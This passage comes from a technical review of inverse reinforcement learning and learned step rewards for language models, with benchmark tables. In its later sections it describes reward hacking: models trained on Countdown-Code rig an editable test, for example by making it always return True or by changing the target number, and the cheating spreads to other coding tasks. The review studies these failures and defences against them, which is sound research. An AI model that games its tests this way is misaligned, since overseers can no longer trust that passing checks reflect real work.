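| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
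| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.8 |

Across four sets of prompts, SODA equalled or beat GAD in 15 of 16 cases, by 0.9 points on average. Chen, Wang and colleagues copied GAD's scores from Ye and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning GAD, so differences of this size could come from the setup. SODA's tenfold saving in time is much less likely to come from the setup.

When the researchers replaced SODA's rejected answers with new ones from the partly trained student, the 3B Qwen model's score fell from 49.2 to 48.5 or 47.8, depending on when they did it. They think this happened because a partly trained student's answers are no longer clearly worse than the teacher's, so the label "rejected" becomes less reliable. Rejected answers from a different student model, or deliberately bad ones from GPT-4o mini, also lowered the score, by 0.9 to 2.2 points.

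SODA extrapolates past the teacher, as Dense-Path REINFORCE extrapolates past the demonstrators, although Chen, Wang and colleagues describe the resulting student as approximately matching the teacher. With ideal data, DPO multiplies the warmed-up model's probabilities by the ratio of the teacher's to the original student's, raised to the power $1/\beta$. If the warm-up already matched the teacher, then in the landlord example with $\beta=1$ the probability of the detailed polite note would rise from the teacher's 50% to 77%. Extrapolation also fits the scores of the Llama 8B student, which beat GPT-5-Chat's on all four sets of prompts.

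SODA depends on the student being clearly worse than the teacher, and Chen, Wang and colleagues expect it to work less well for students of around 72 billion parameters or more. It was also tested only on chat answers, where the whole response is visible. When a model reasons before answering, DPO needs the same intractable sum over reasoning traces as SFT. Cai and colleagues tested repeated DPO, a method similar to SODA that starts from an SFT model and always treats the reference answer as preferred. On DeepMath it scored 36.9%, more than 20 points below RARO and also below the untrained model.

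## Rewards for single reasoning steps and agent actions

RARO, RAL and GAD score each response once, and GRPO applies that score equally to every token in it. This is crude but workable for a short response. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a school mathematics competition. In one software-engineering set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. In each turn the model writes a message, often with a tool call such as running a command, and the environment replies. If an agent makes one fatal mistake at turn 3 of a 64-turn task and acts sensibly afterwards, training discourages the other 63 turns as strongly as the third.

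A process reward model, which scores each step, would better identify the steps at fault. Developers usually train one on steps that people have labelled, which is laborious. Alternatively, they sample many continuations from each step and count how many reach the right answer, which takes compute and a verifier. IRL can instead use expert traces that include the reasoning. These show what an expert does at each point, so a reward inferred from them might score steps that nobody has labelled. But the discriminator's input must then include the reasoning, which RARO and RAL leave out, and an expert's style of reasoning is easy to recognise.

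### Training on matched and corrupted traces

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with the style problem by changing what the discriminator has to separate. Their method, R-AIRL, appeared at ICML in 2026. The discriminator is a language model that gives each token a probability $D$ of belonging to a good trace. It trains on four kinds of trace:

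| Label | Written by the expert | Written by the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Original traces | Traces with the same final answer as the expert's |
| Bad | Traces with planted errors | Traces with a different final answer |

Each label includes text by both writers, so style is a much weaker clue. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a program adds the errors by flipping a plus or minus sign, changing a number slightly, or swapping the final answer with an earlier number. For MMLU-Pro (ten-option questions from many subjects) and MedReason (medical exam questions), ChatGPT-5.2 writes plausible reasoning that ends in a wrong option.

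A token's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$. Fanconi and colleagues compared scoring every token, every fifteenth token, and only the last token. Unscored tokens take the score of the next scored token.

Before each update, however, R-AIRL averages the step rewards over the whole trace, and GRPO uses that average as the trace's only score. If nine steps earn +1 and one earns −4, the average is 0.5, and the bad step gets the same credit as the good ones. Step rewards can change which traces score higher, but training still reinforces or discourages each trace as a whole.

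### R-AIRL as a training signal

The table gives accuracy in per cent on held-out questions. The last column is GRPO with a verifier.

| Dataset and policy | SFT | R-AIRL, last token | R-AIRL, every 15 tokens | R-AIRL, every token | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
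| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| MedReason, Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

The best version of R-AIRL beats SFT in seven of the nine comparisons and loses to it with Llama on MMLU-Pro and MedReason. It gains 14 to 16 points on GSM8K. The other four wins are between 1.7 and 2.5 points, about the size of the 95% margin of error on each score, and choosing the best of three versions after the test slightly inflates them.

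Finer rewards did not help on average. The version that scores only the last token beat SFT in seven rows, the one that scores every fifteenth token in six, and the one that scores every token in four. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, scoring every token cut accuracy to just over half that of SFT. Fanconi and colleagues think that scoring more tokens gives the discriminator's mistakes more influence. In the unstable runs, the policy's reward rose, or the discriminator's accuracy fell towards 50%, without any lasting gain in the policy's accuracy, so neither change is evidence of a better policy.

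The verifier beat every version of R-AIRL in every row. R-AIRL already checks whether the policy's answer matches the expert's, and when the answer is a number or a letter, that check is itself a verifier, as long as the expert is right. In an ablation with Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, accuracy was 56% with this check and 31% without it. Planted errors barely changed the policy's accuracy, but they improved the reward. The chance that a right trace outscored a wrong one rose from 77% to 85%, and the reward's correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

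R-AIRL needs no separate answer key because the demonstrations contain one. When demonstrations end in short, checkable answers, GRPO could reward matching those answers directly, and would probably do better on these benchmarks. R-AIRL would be more valuable for tasks without such answers, but there the policy's traces can't be sorted by whether their answers match, and the 31% result is the closest evidence for how well it would work.

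### R-AIRL as a reranker and an error locator

Fanconi and colleagues also used the trained reward for best-of-N selection among 16 traces per question. Its choices were more accurate than a random pick from the same 16 in 26 of 27 combinations of model, dataset and version.

The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the failed Qwen2.5-7B policy in the table, but that policy only rose from 38.4% to 55.7%, still far below the 70.1% that SFT reached with one answer per question. For policies trained with the last-token version, usually the strongest, the change ranged from −1.0 to +6.4 points.

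The transfer test is better evidence that the reward generalizes. Reward models from Llama and Qwen3, trained on each of the three datasets, reranked answers written by an SFT version of Qwen2.5-7B. All 18 combinations improved on a random pick, by 1.9 to 13.0 points. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer, is a stronger baseline. The reward beat it with few samples, but voting caught up as the number grew. Voting weighted by reward did best overall.

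To test whether the reward can locate reasoning errors, the researchers took correct GSM8K traces and planted one error in each, either a swapped operator or a changed number. They then looked for the sharpest drop in reward from one token to the next. The headline figure of 86.1% is for Llama, with a reward every 15 tokens and credit for any guess within seven tokens of the error. Because the traces are short, chance alone would score about 56%. The results are more impressive on a harder test, with a reward on every token and a tolerance of one token, where the three models found between 48% and 66% of the errors, against about 12% by chance.

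But the planted errors are of the same kinds that were labelled as bad in the discriminator's training data. The evidence on natural mistakes is limited to a handful of examples. In one, the reward stayed positive through the valid steps and fell sharply at "12 - 2/3(12) = 4". The arithmetic in that line is correct, so the fault must lie in how the model set up the problem, which is harder to detect than a flipped sign. Nobody has measured how often the reward detects natural mistakes like this one.

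### Alternating between reward and policy

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same likelihood rule as RARO, but its reward network scores every token, and the scores for a trace $\tau$ sum to a total $R(\tau)$. The rule requires traces from the policy that is optimal for the current reward.

Finding that optimal policy would take a full reinforcement learning run after every small change to the reward. rePIRL avoids this with the weights that Shi and colleagues used on small recurrent networks in 2018. It samples traces from the current policy and weights each by $e^{R(\tau)}/\pi(\tau)$, rescaled so that the weights in a batch add up to one. It then updates the reward once, updates the policy with a bonus for varied output, and repeats the cycle. Suppose the policy generates two traces equally often and one has a reward one point higher. That trace gets 73% of the weight,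 because the optimal policy would generate it 2.7 times as often as the other. Once the current policy does so, the weights are equal and no correction is needed.

Long traces make these weights unstable. If two traces have the same total reward but their log-probabilities differ by 10, which is a small gap for texts of a thousand tokens, the less probable one gets about 22,000 times the weight. A single improbable trace can then dominate the update. Wu and colleagues compute the weights as logarithms, which prevents numerical overflow but not this imbalance. Still, on their maths tests the weighted version did better than giving the policy more updates per round.

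Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the demonstrations, four traces for each of 7,000 maths and 7,000 coding problems. The table gives average accuracy over five maths and two coding benchmarks. RLOO, which is related to GRPO, was trained only on whether the final answer was right. Math-Shepherd trains its reward model on sampled continuations, RL Tango trains a second language model to score steps, and PRIME learns its step rewards from whether answers are correct.

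| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, maths | Qwen2.5-3B, coding | Qwen3-4B, maths | Qwen3-4B, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| SFT on the expert traces | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| RL Tango | 30.2 | 25.6 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Math-Shepherd | 30.7 | 25.7 | 36.1 | 36.4 |
| PRIME | 29.9 | 25.2 | 39.3 | 31.1 |
| RLOO | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| rePIRL | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

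rePIRL has the highest average in every column, but the maths margins are fragile. The AIME set has only 30 problems and counts as much in the average as the 500 problems of another benchmark. On the 3B model, rePIRL solved three AIME problems and RLOO solved one, and those two problems account for about three quarters of the 1.8-point lead. When the researchers sampled 16 answers per problem instead of taking the single most likely one, the lead over RLOO shrank to 0.7 points. The coding gains are larger, at 3.6 and 4.3 points over RLOO, and training took 13.3 hours on the 3B maths run, compared with 9 for RLOO and 14.6 for PRIME.

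The rePIRL algorithm that Wu and colleagues ran uses a verifier in two places, although they present rePIRL as the method with the fewest assumptions. The policy's reward is mostly correctness, with the learned reward added at a weight of 0.05 or 0.1. The verifier also sorts the policy's traces, so that correct ones are added to the expert's and only incorrect ones count against the policy. Without this sorting, the 3B model's average maths score fell from 33.5 to 31.7, the same as RLOO's.

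One experiment removed correctness from the policy's reward. Accuracy on the 500-problem maths benchmark rose by 13.6 points over the original 3B model, so the learned reward can improve a policy by itself. This run may still have relied on an answer key while the reward was being learned, because the researchers describe no change to the sorting. In another experiment, they froze a trained reward model and used it to train a fresh Qwen3-4B on a different maths dataset. The only other signal was a penalty for badly formatted answers, and the result was close to that of training with a verifier.

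The learned reward also helped where most answers were wrong, as RAL's discriminator did on chemical formulas. Wu and colleagues collected problems that the original Qwen3-4B failed. Training on correctness made almost no progress on them for a long time, while training on the learned reward improved the policy early and reached higher accuracy.

### Step rewards from correctness labels

Other methods drop the expert and keep the verifier. Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AIRL-S*, train a step discriminator whose positive examples are mainly the policy's own answers that a verifier marked correct. The discriminator takes the form that Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017:

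$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi}$$

where $f$ is a learned score for a reasoning step and $\pi$ is the policy's probability of writing that step. The reward, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, simplifies to $f - \log \pi$, so a step earns more if successful traces contain it more often than the policy would write it. The policy trains on an equal mixture of this reward and correctness.

On a 500-problem maths benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B reached 76.6% when trained on correctness alone, 79.4% on the step reward alone, and 80.2% on the mixture. The step reward still depends on an answer key, which was used to select its positive examples. The reward also transferred to an older Mistral model. Using it to choose among 64 answers raised that model's accuracy on the same benchmark from 28.6% to 46.6%, compared with 44.2% for the best conventionally trained reward model. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested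 only tasks with checkable answers.

PRIME's implicit process rewards need no discriminator. A reward model starts as a copy of a reference model, and training adjusts it until

$$\beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{reward}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

predicts whether the whole answer is correct. Each term of the sum is then the reward for one token. This uses the same ratio as the token rewards read from an SFT model, but the labels here say "right" or "wrong" instead of "the expert wrote this".

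A perfectly trained model of this kind would divide the credit sensibly, with each term measuring how much its token changed the reference model's prospects of finishing well. Suppose the total reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, up to a constant, and $\beta = 1$. A step that raises the chance of finishing correctly from 50% to 90% then receives a reward of 0.31, and one that lowers it from 50% to 10% receives −0.46. The sampled-continuation method estimates much the same quantity directly from samples.

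Wu and colleagues object that such a reward only spreads the final outcome over the steps, so it misses qualities like conciseness that an expert's traces might show. This is a fair argument in principle for learning from experts, but their benchmarks do not test it because they measure only final accuracy. In the comparison by Jin and colleagues, AIRL-S averaged 55.3% on three maths benchmarks and PRIME averaged 50.2%. About two thirds of that gap came from three AIME problems.

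### Several imperfect demonstrators

All these methods treat the expert as good. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask what can be inferred when every demonstrator is flawed, but in different ways. Someone first declares a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far demonstrator $k$ falls short of the best possible behaviour. The method keeps only the rewards $r$ that satisfy

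$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns under $r$, with later rewards discounted. Each new demonstrator can only shrink this set. Many rewards usually remain, so the method picks the one that most separates the average demonstrator from a policy known to be bad:

$$\max_r\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_r(\pi_k) - J_r(\pi_{\text{bad}})$$

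The maximum-entropy baseline instead assumes that all demonstrators pursue the same reward with varying amounts of noise. Demonstrator $k$ picks an action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta_k Q(s,a)}$, where $Q$ is a soft Q-function, as in *IQ-Learn*, and $\beta_k$ reflects the demonstrator's declared quality. Fitting the reward by maximum likelihood favours whatever the demonstrators do most often. If nine of ten equally trusted demonstrators pick the wrong tool, the wrong tool gets the higher reward. Kim and colleagues prove that their own set of rewards can approach the right answer even if no demonstrator is near-perfect, as long as the demonstrators' combined skills cover enough of the task.

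An experiment supports this, using a simulated maze with 20 shortcuts and demonstrators who each knew one. Under the inferred reward, the truly best route fell short of the optimum by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. With the maximum-entropy baseline, the shortfall decreased only from 0.564 to 0.550.

The language model test used Qwen2.5-1.5B and arithmetic questions that take one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "power". Each of five demonstrators wrote the correct call for one tool and the placeholder "unknown" for the other four. Kim and colleagues measured how often the inferred reward was higher for the correct list of calls than for one with at most one error. Their method averaged 70.2%, rising from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five. The maximum-entropy baseline averaged 32.3%, below the 50% that a constant reward would get.

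Much of this gap may come from the bad policy, which wrote "unknown" for every call. When the right tool is "add", one demonstrator in five writes "add" and the other four write "unknown". Subtracting the bad policy leaves a positive weight on "add" and a negative one on "unknown", so the objective penalizes the placeholder. The maximum-entropy objective does not subtract a bad policy. A real developer would need a comparably informative example of bad behaviour and limits on each demonstrator's shortfall. Kim and colleagues concede that these limits are often unknown and suggest tuning them like any other training setting.

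### How far the evidence reaches for agents

The arithmetic test involves tool calls but has little else in common with an agent's work, because the model writes all its calls in one turn and no tool's reply changes what it should do next. Kim and colleagues also trained no policy on the inferred reward. As of December 2026, theirs appears to be the only IRL study aimed at tool use by language models. There seems to be no published test on web browsing, on coding agents that work through a repository, or on clinical tasks (MedReason consists of exam questions). Wu and colleagues list agents as future work for rePIRL.

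Developers of agents do use step rewards, but get them in other ways. For agents that operate a screen, *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a shift from hand-written rules to vision-language models as judges. The rules are accurate but hard to extend to open-ended tasks, and the models often cannot see the relevant state of the computer. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports that one trained step reward added 7.7 points to the success rate on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) explains that another system, iStar, derives implicit step rewards from preferences between whole runs. None of these methods infers a reward from demonstrations alone. The closest method is in robotics, where *TAD* (2026) learns a discriminator's reward from a teacher's trajectories and treats the discriminator's accuracy and the robot's success as measures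 that can diverge.

When a model solves a maths problem, the text so far is essentially the whole state. But an agent's log can leave out facts that decided the outcome, and Zhang proves that it may then be impossible to tell even whether an action helped or hurt.

Suppose an expert engineer restarts a server in half of all incidents, guided by a dashboard that the log doesn't record, and fixes every incident. Perhaps the restarts were essential in those incidents and would have been harmless in the others. Or perhaps they made no difference, and restarting in the other incidents would have caused an outage. Restarting at random would help on average in the first situation and hurt in the second, but the logs are identical, so no reward inferred from them can distinguish the two. Developers can tell them apart by restoring the system to its state before the action, trying the alternatives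 and comparing the results. This is possible with a copy of a code repository, but rarely with a live website or a patient.

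## Adding an inferred reward to an automatic check

Some of the methods that score reasoning steps, such as rePIRL, add a learned reward to the verifier's reward, and Jin and colleagues got their best results by weighting the two equally. In maths, a correct final answer is most of what people want, but on other tasks the verifier misses something important. For example, unit tests accept a repaired program even if the model has discarded the programmer's code and written its own, and a model can pass some tests by cheating.

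Damani, Puri, Shenfeld and Andreas designed verifier-gated adversarial reinforcement learning (VARL) for such tasks and described it in *Right in the Right Way* in July 2026. It trains the policy with GRPO on the reward

$$r(x,y) = v(x,y)\cdot D(\phi(y), x)$$

where $v$ is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if not, and $D$ is the discriminator's probability that the answer is a demonstration. The feature map $\phi$ determines what the discriminator reads.

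### Why multiply instead of add

Suppose a model has to write code that passes a test, and it can edit the test file. With invented numbers for the discriminator, the two ways of combining the rewards give:

| Outcome | Verifier | Discriminator | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Honest but wrong | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Rigged test | 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.02 |

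Under the sum, a correct solution earns more than a rigged test, but the model can't be sure of producing one. If its honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, they earn 0.54 on average, about half of what rigging the test earns. Honest attempts earn more than rigging under the sum only if they succeed more than 60% of the time, while under the product they need to succeed only 4% of the time. Giving the discriminator more than 2.5 times the verifier's weight would also make honest attempts earn more under the sum at a 20% success rate, but a developer would have to find the right weight, and wrong answers that resemble demonstrations would earn more. The product has no weight to tune, but it depends on the discriminator detecting rigged tests. A rigged test that the discriminator rates at 0.5 earns as much as an honest solution.

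Damani and colleagues compared the two on tasks described below. The choice made little difference in bug fixing, where small edits both pass the tests and look human-written. On a task with an editable test, the model could still gain reward by cheating when the rewards were added.

Other teams have found the same problem with adding rewards together. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained Qwen3-4B on correctness plus a reward for brevity. Adding the two rewards gave a pass@4 score of 0.220. Rewarding brevity only when the main condition was met gave 0.581, with answers 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, describes a run in which a summed reward kept rising after step 1,302 while accuracy fell. It also recommends rewarding style only on correct answers. The method most similar to VARL, *Generative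 Adversarial Reasoner* (2025), does add its two rewards, but its discriminator judges whether reasoning is sound, not whether it resembles a demonstration.

### Why the reward is the probability itself

The traditional log-odds reward, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, backfires behind a verifier. A correct answer that the discriminator rates at 0.1 earns −2.2, while a wrong answer earns 0, so the model would do better to fail. Damani and colleagues compared four formulas, and these are the rewards they give to a correct answer:

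| Formula | $D=0.1$ | $D=0.5$ | $D=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −2.20 | 0 | 6.91 |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6.91 |
| $\sqrt{D/(1-D)}$ | 0.33 | 1.00 | 31.6 |
| $D$ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.999 |

The middle two are never negative but have no upper limit, so one answer with an extreme score can dominate a training batch. Only the probability is both positive and bounded.

With a perfect discriminator, the policy's average reward for a prompt is

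$$\alpha\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4}\Delta\right), \qquad \Delta = \sum_z \frac{(\rho(z)-\pi(z))^2}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of answers that pass the verifier, and $\rho$ and $\pi$ are the distributions of the demonstrations and of the policy's passing answers after applying $\phi$. The distance $\Delta$, the Vincze-Le Cam divergence, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they do not overlap.

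When the inferred reward is multiplied by the result of the check, a policy can earn more by matching the demonstrations more closely, even if it gives fewer correct answers. A policy that passes 60% of the time and matches the demonstrations exactly earns 0.30, while one that passes 90% of the time with $\Delta = 0.8$ earns 0.27. Damani and colleagues say that the gate makes correctness the primary objective. That is true of any single answer, since no wrong answer can earn more than a right one, but it is less true of the policy as a whole.

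### What the discriminator reads

The feature map always hides the reasoning trace, which the demonstrations may lack. For stories, it also hides the text itself from the discriminator. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite describes each story under five headings (plot, characters, coherence, style and originality), with at most three sentences per heading, and the discriminator compares the descriptions.

In an ablation where the discriminator read the full stories, it relied heavily on their length. The policy's answers then swung between long and short as the two models adapted to each other, and the verifier's reward was lower.

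The discriminator also trains only on answers that passed the verifier. Failed answers receive no reward regardless of the discriminator's score, and training on them would teach it to separate human work from obvious mistakes. The other stabilisers resemble those in RARO and RAL. The discriminator trains alone for 20 steps before policy training starts, and it skips updates when its accuracy on the newest answers reaches 80%. Half of its generated examples are recent, and the other half are sampled at random from all passing answers so far.

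### Bug fixing and story writing

The bug-fixing data contain 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming competitions, each with unit tests and a person's repair, plus 500 for testing. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as reinforcement learning on the unit tests alone. But training on the unit tests alone taught the model to rewrite whole programs, while VARL's repairs stayed close to the original code, as human repairs do. SFT also made small edits but fixed fewer programs.

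In one example, the program stored the result of Python's `sort()`, which returns `None`, and used `^` instead of `**` for powers. The SFT model fixed the operator but not the sorting bug. The model trained on tests alone replaced the program with a different, wrong algorithm. VARL's model fixed both bugs and changed almost nothing else.

A developer who knows that small edits matter could reward them directly, so this experiment mostly shows that the discriminator can find such a preference without anyone specifying it. This ability would be more useful for tasks such as writing fiction, where nobody can list the preferences in advance.

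For stories, the team trained a Llama model on 25,000 Reddit writing prompts with highly rated human replies. The verifier was a fixed LLM judge, a Gemini model that picks the better of two stories, so it could be manipulated in ways that unit tests can't. With GPT-5.5 as the final judge, VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge alone did slightly better, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human ones, and 30% were overwritten, which was almost never true of stories from the other methods. VARL kept most of the variety of human stories. SFT lowered the win rate because its stories became incoherent and repetitive, and training on the discriminator alone raised it only slightly.

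The measure of variety comes from an LLM that labels 15 features of each story, including tone and descriptiveness. The descriptions that VARL's discriminator reads also cover tone and descriptiveness, so the model was partly tested on what it had trained to match. The result is weaker evidence about qualities that the descriptions leave out.

### A task with an editable test

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a task to measure reward hacking exactly. The model receives two Python files. One contains numbers, a target and a blank for an arithmetic expression, and the other contains the test. The model returns both files, and the training reward depends on whether the returned test passes. The researchers separately check the expression against the original puzzle, which the model can't alter.

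A model can cheat in two ways. Given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, one trained model replaced the test with a function that always returns "True". Another changed the target to 175, the value of its expression, 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on this reward, and only two learned to cheat. They then tried fine-tuning the models before reinforcement learning, using about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, which had sometimes rigged the test when it couldn't solve a puzzle. Only 1.2% of these solutions involved cheating, but after reinforcement learning Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of problems. Llama 3.1 8B, trained the same way, stayed near zero. The cheating spread to HumanEval, a set of ordinary coding problems, where the share of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions that involved cheating rose from 3% to 38%.

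Damani and colleagues made the task harder, with 15,000 demonstrations of which 10% cheat. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on these and started every other method from the resulting SFT model. With reinforcement learning on the editable test, the model gave up on the arithmetic and rigged the test more than 96% of the time, whether the KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model had a weight of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. The model trained with VARL cheated 1% of the time, and its accuracy came close to that of a model trained on a test it couldn't edit. SFT and the discriminator alone produced little cheating but barely improved accuracy.

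Cheating appeared under VARL around step 30, then fell almost to zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once rigged tests became common, the discriminator learned to recognise them as the model's output.

Their measure may miss some cheating. They count an answer as a hack if it passes the model's version of the test but fails the original, and they run both tests on the model's own solution file. Unless the original test also restores the puzzle's numbers, a model that changes the target would pass it. In Khalifa and colleagues' runs, a Qwen2.5-3B model without SFT cheated by changing the target.

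### Why the KL penalty did not stop the cheating

Damani and colleagues argue that a KL penalty works on tokens, while cheating is a property of the whole answer. A rigged submission differs from what the SFT model would write at only a few tokens. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports supporting evidence from outside language. In four simulated environments, penalising changes in the situations an agent reached prevented hacking better than penalising changes in its choice of actions.

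But in text, the token penalties add up to the KL divergence between whole answers, so the level at which they apply can't be the full explanation. The reference policy matters more. Suppose that the SFT model cheats 10% of the time, as its demonstrations do, and that a cheat always passes while an honest attempt passes with probability $p$. If the policy can change only how often it cheats, its best odds of cheating are

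$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\; e^{(1-p)/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.01$, the heaviest penalty in the experiment, the model ends up cheating most of the time unless honest attempts succeed about 98% of the time. The penalty for cheating every time instead of 10% of the time is $0.01 \times \log 10$, or 0.023, which is very small compared with a reward of 1. A much heavier penalty would change this, but it would also limit honest improvement, since it penalizes every departure from the SFT model.

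The discriminator scores cheats lower as the policy cheats more often. If cheats make up a share $h$ of the policy's passing answers, a perfect discriminator gives a cheat a score of $0.1/(0.1+h)$. This score is 0.5 when the policy cheats as often as the demonstrations do ($h = 0.1$) and 0.09 when the policy always cheats, at which point an honest solution scores close to 1.

The same formula doesn't explain why cheating fell as low as 1%. At that rate a perfect discriminator would score a cheat at 0.91 and an honest solution at 0.48, which should push cheating back towards the demonstrators' 10%. Cheating may have stayed low because the discriminator kept training on old cheats from the early spike, or because a policy that rarely cheats gives GRPO few cheats to reinforce.

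KL penalties fail to preserve variety for a similar reason. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of instability in reinforcement learning, points out that the usual reverse KL doesn't penalise a policy for dropping some of what the reference policy would write. If the reference policy writes ominous stories 10% of the time, a policy that does so half the time adds only 0.51 to the KL divergence, which is a penalty of 0.005 at a weight of 0.01. On stories, even the heaviest KL penalty left the model further from human writing than VARL did. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) had already argued on theoretical grounds that a KL penalty towards a model that predicts a trusted policy can't reliably control an advanced agent.

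### Other remedies, and what VARL needs

Khalifa and colleagues found simpler ways to prevent most of the cheating. When they removed the cheating solutions before SFT, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of puzzles, the best result of any remedy they tried. Cutting the reward for detected cheats also worked, and larger cuts led to less cheating. Telling the model not to change the test suppressed cheating too, but the stricter wording also reduced its true success rate to zero. Filtering and penalties both require someone to recognise a cheat, which is easy here because comparing the files reveals it. VARL doesn't need a definition of cheating, but it does need mostly honest demonstrations.

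Damani and colleagues don't claim that VARL will always prevent hacking. Careful engineering reduced the instability of adversarial training but didn't eliminate it, and the choice of feature map strongly affects what the policy learns. They haven't tested VARL with few demonstrations or with a verifier that makes random errors.

Bou and colleagues object that VARL still needs a verifier to define success, so it can't be used for tasks without one. RAL matched a verifier on Countdown-Code with the discriminator alone, while VARL's discriminator-only baseline barely improved. But RAL's best discriminator was far larger than its policy, and training lasted up to 10,000 steps. VARL's was the same size as its policy, and one pass through its 15,000 prompts at 128 per step takes about 117 steps. Bou and colleagues also saw little tampering with the test, but all their references were honest, and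 the discriminator's prompt stated whether the test file had changed.

They also tested a product of the two rewards, as in VARL, with a discriminator the size of the policy. The product scored 92.5% on multiplication, against 93.8% for the verifier alone, and 85.4% on Countdown-Code, against 85.8%. The discriminator therefore added nothing where the verifier covered the whole task. On chemical formulas, the product scored 77.6% and the verifier alone 67.9%. Partial credit for wrong answers may have helped RAL on this task, but it can't explain the product's gain, because the product gives every wrong formula zero.

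## Comparison with supervised and preference-based training

RAL did much better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on multiplication but worse on chemical formulas, although both learned from the same reference answers. With an unrestricted reward and exact optimisation, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would produce the same policy as SFT, so any advantage has to come from how real models learn from limited data. Researchers have proposed several explanations, with different predictions about when IRL should outperform SFT.

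### Compounding errors

The oldest explanation is that a policy trained to copy demonstrations drifts away from them. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) models generation as a chain in which each step has a small probability $\epsilon$ of producing a token that never occurs in the data. An answer of $T$ tokens then contains no such token with probability $(1-\epsilon)^T$. If $\epsilon = 0.001$, this probability is 90% for a 100-token answer but only 37% for a 1,000-token answer.

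IRL is supposed to help because it matches the expert's states as well as its actions, so a robot that has drifted can earn reward by returning to the expert's path. In text, a state is the answer so far, which SFT already matches token by token. Cundy and Ermon prove that if a model can't delete text, matching states and actions under the KL divergence amounts to SFT with less weight on later tokens. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues similarly that learning to recover from mistakes is a poor reason to train a model on its own outputs unless it has some way to backtrack.

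The worst-case bound behind the worry is also too pessimistic for models trained by likelihood. The old analysis starts from an error rate per token and assumes that each error can forfeit all the reward still to come, which gives $T^2\epsilon$. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, work instead with $\rho$, the chance that the copy departs from the expert anywhere in an answer. A copy that never departs earns what the expert earns, so if the total reward for an answer is between 0 and $R$,

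$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le R\,\rho$$

where $J$ is the average total reward, $\pi^*$ the expert and $\hat\pi$ the copy. A copy that departs in 5% of answers loses at most 5% of the maximum reward, whether the answers have 100 tokens or 10,000. For an expert who always gives the same answer to a prompt, $\rho$ is the same whether one follows the expert's text or the copy's, because the two are identical up to the first departure. The demonstrations therefore already measure the risk of drift.

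For such an expert, likelihood training on $n$ demonstrations keeps the loss below

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

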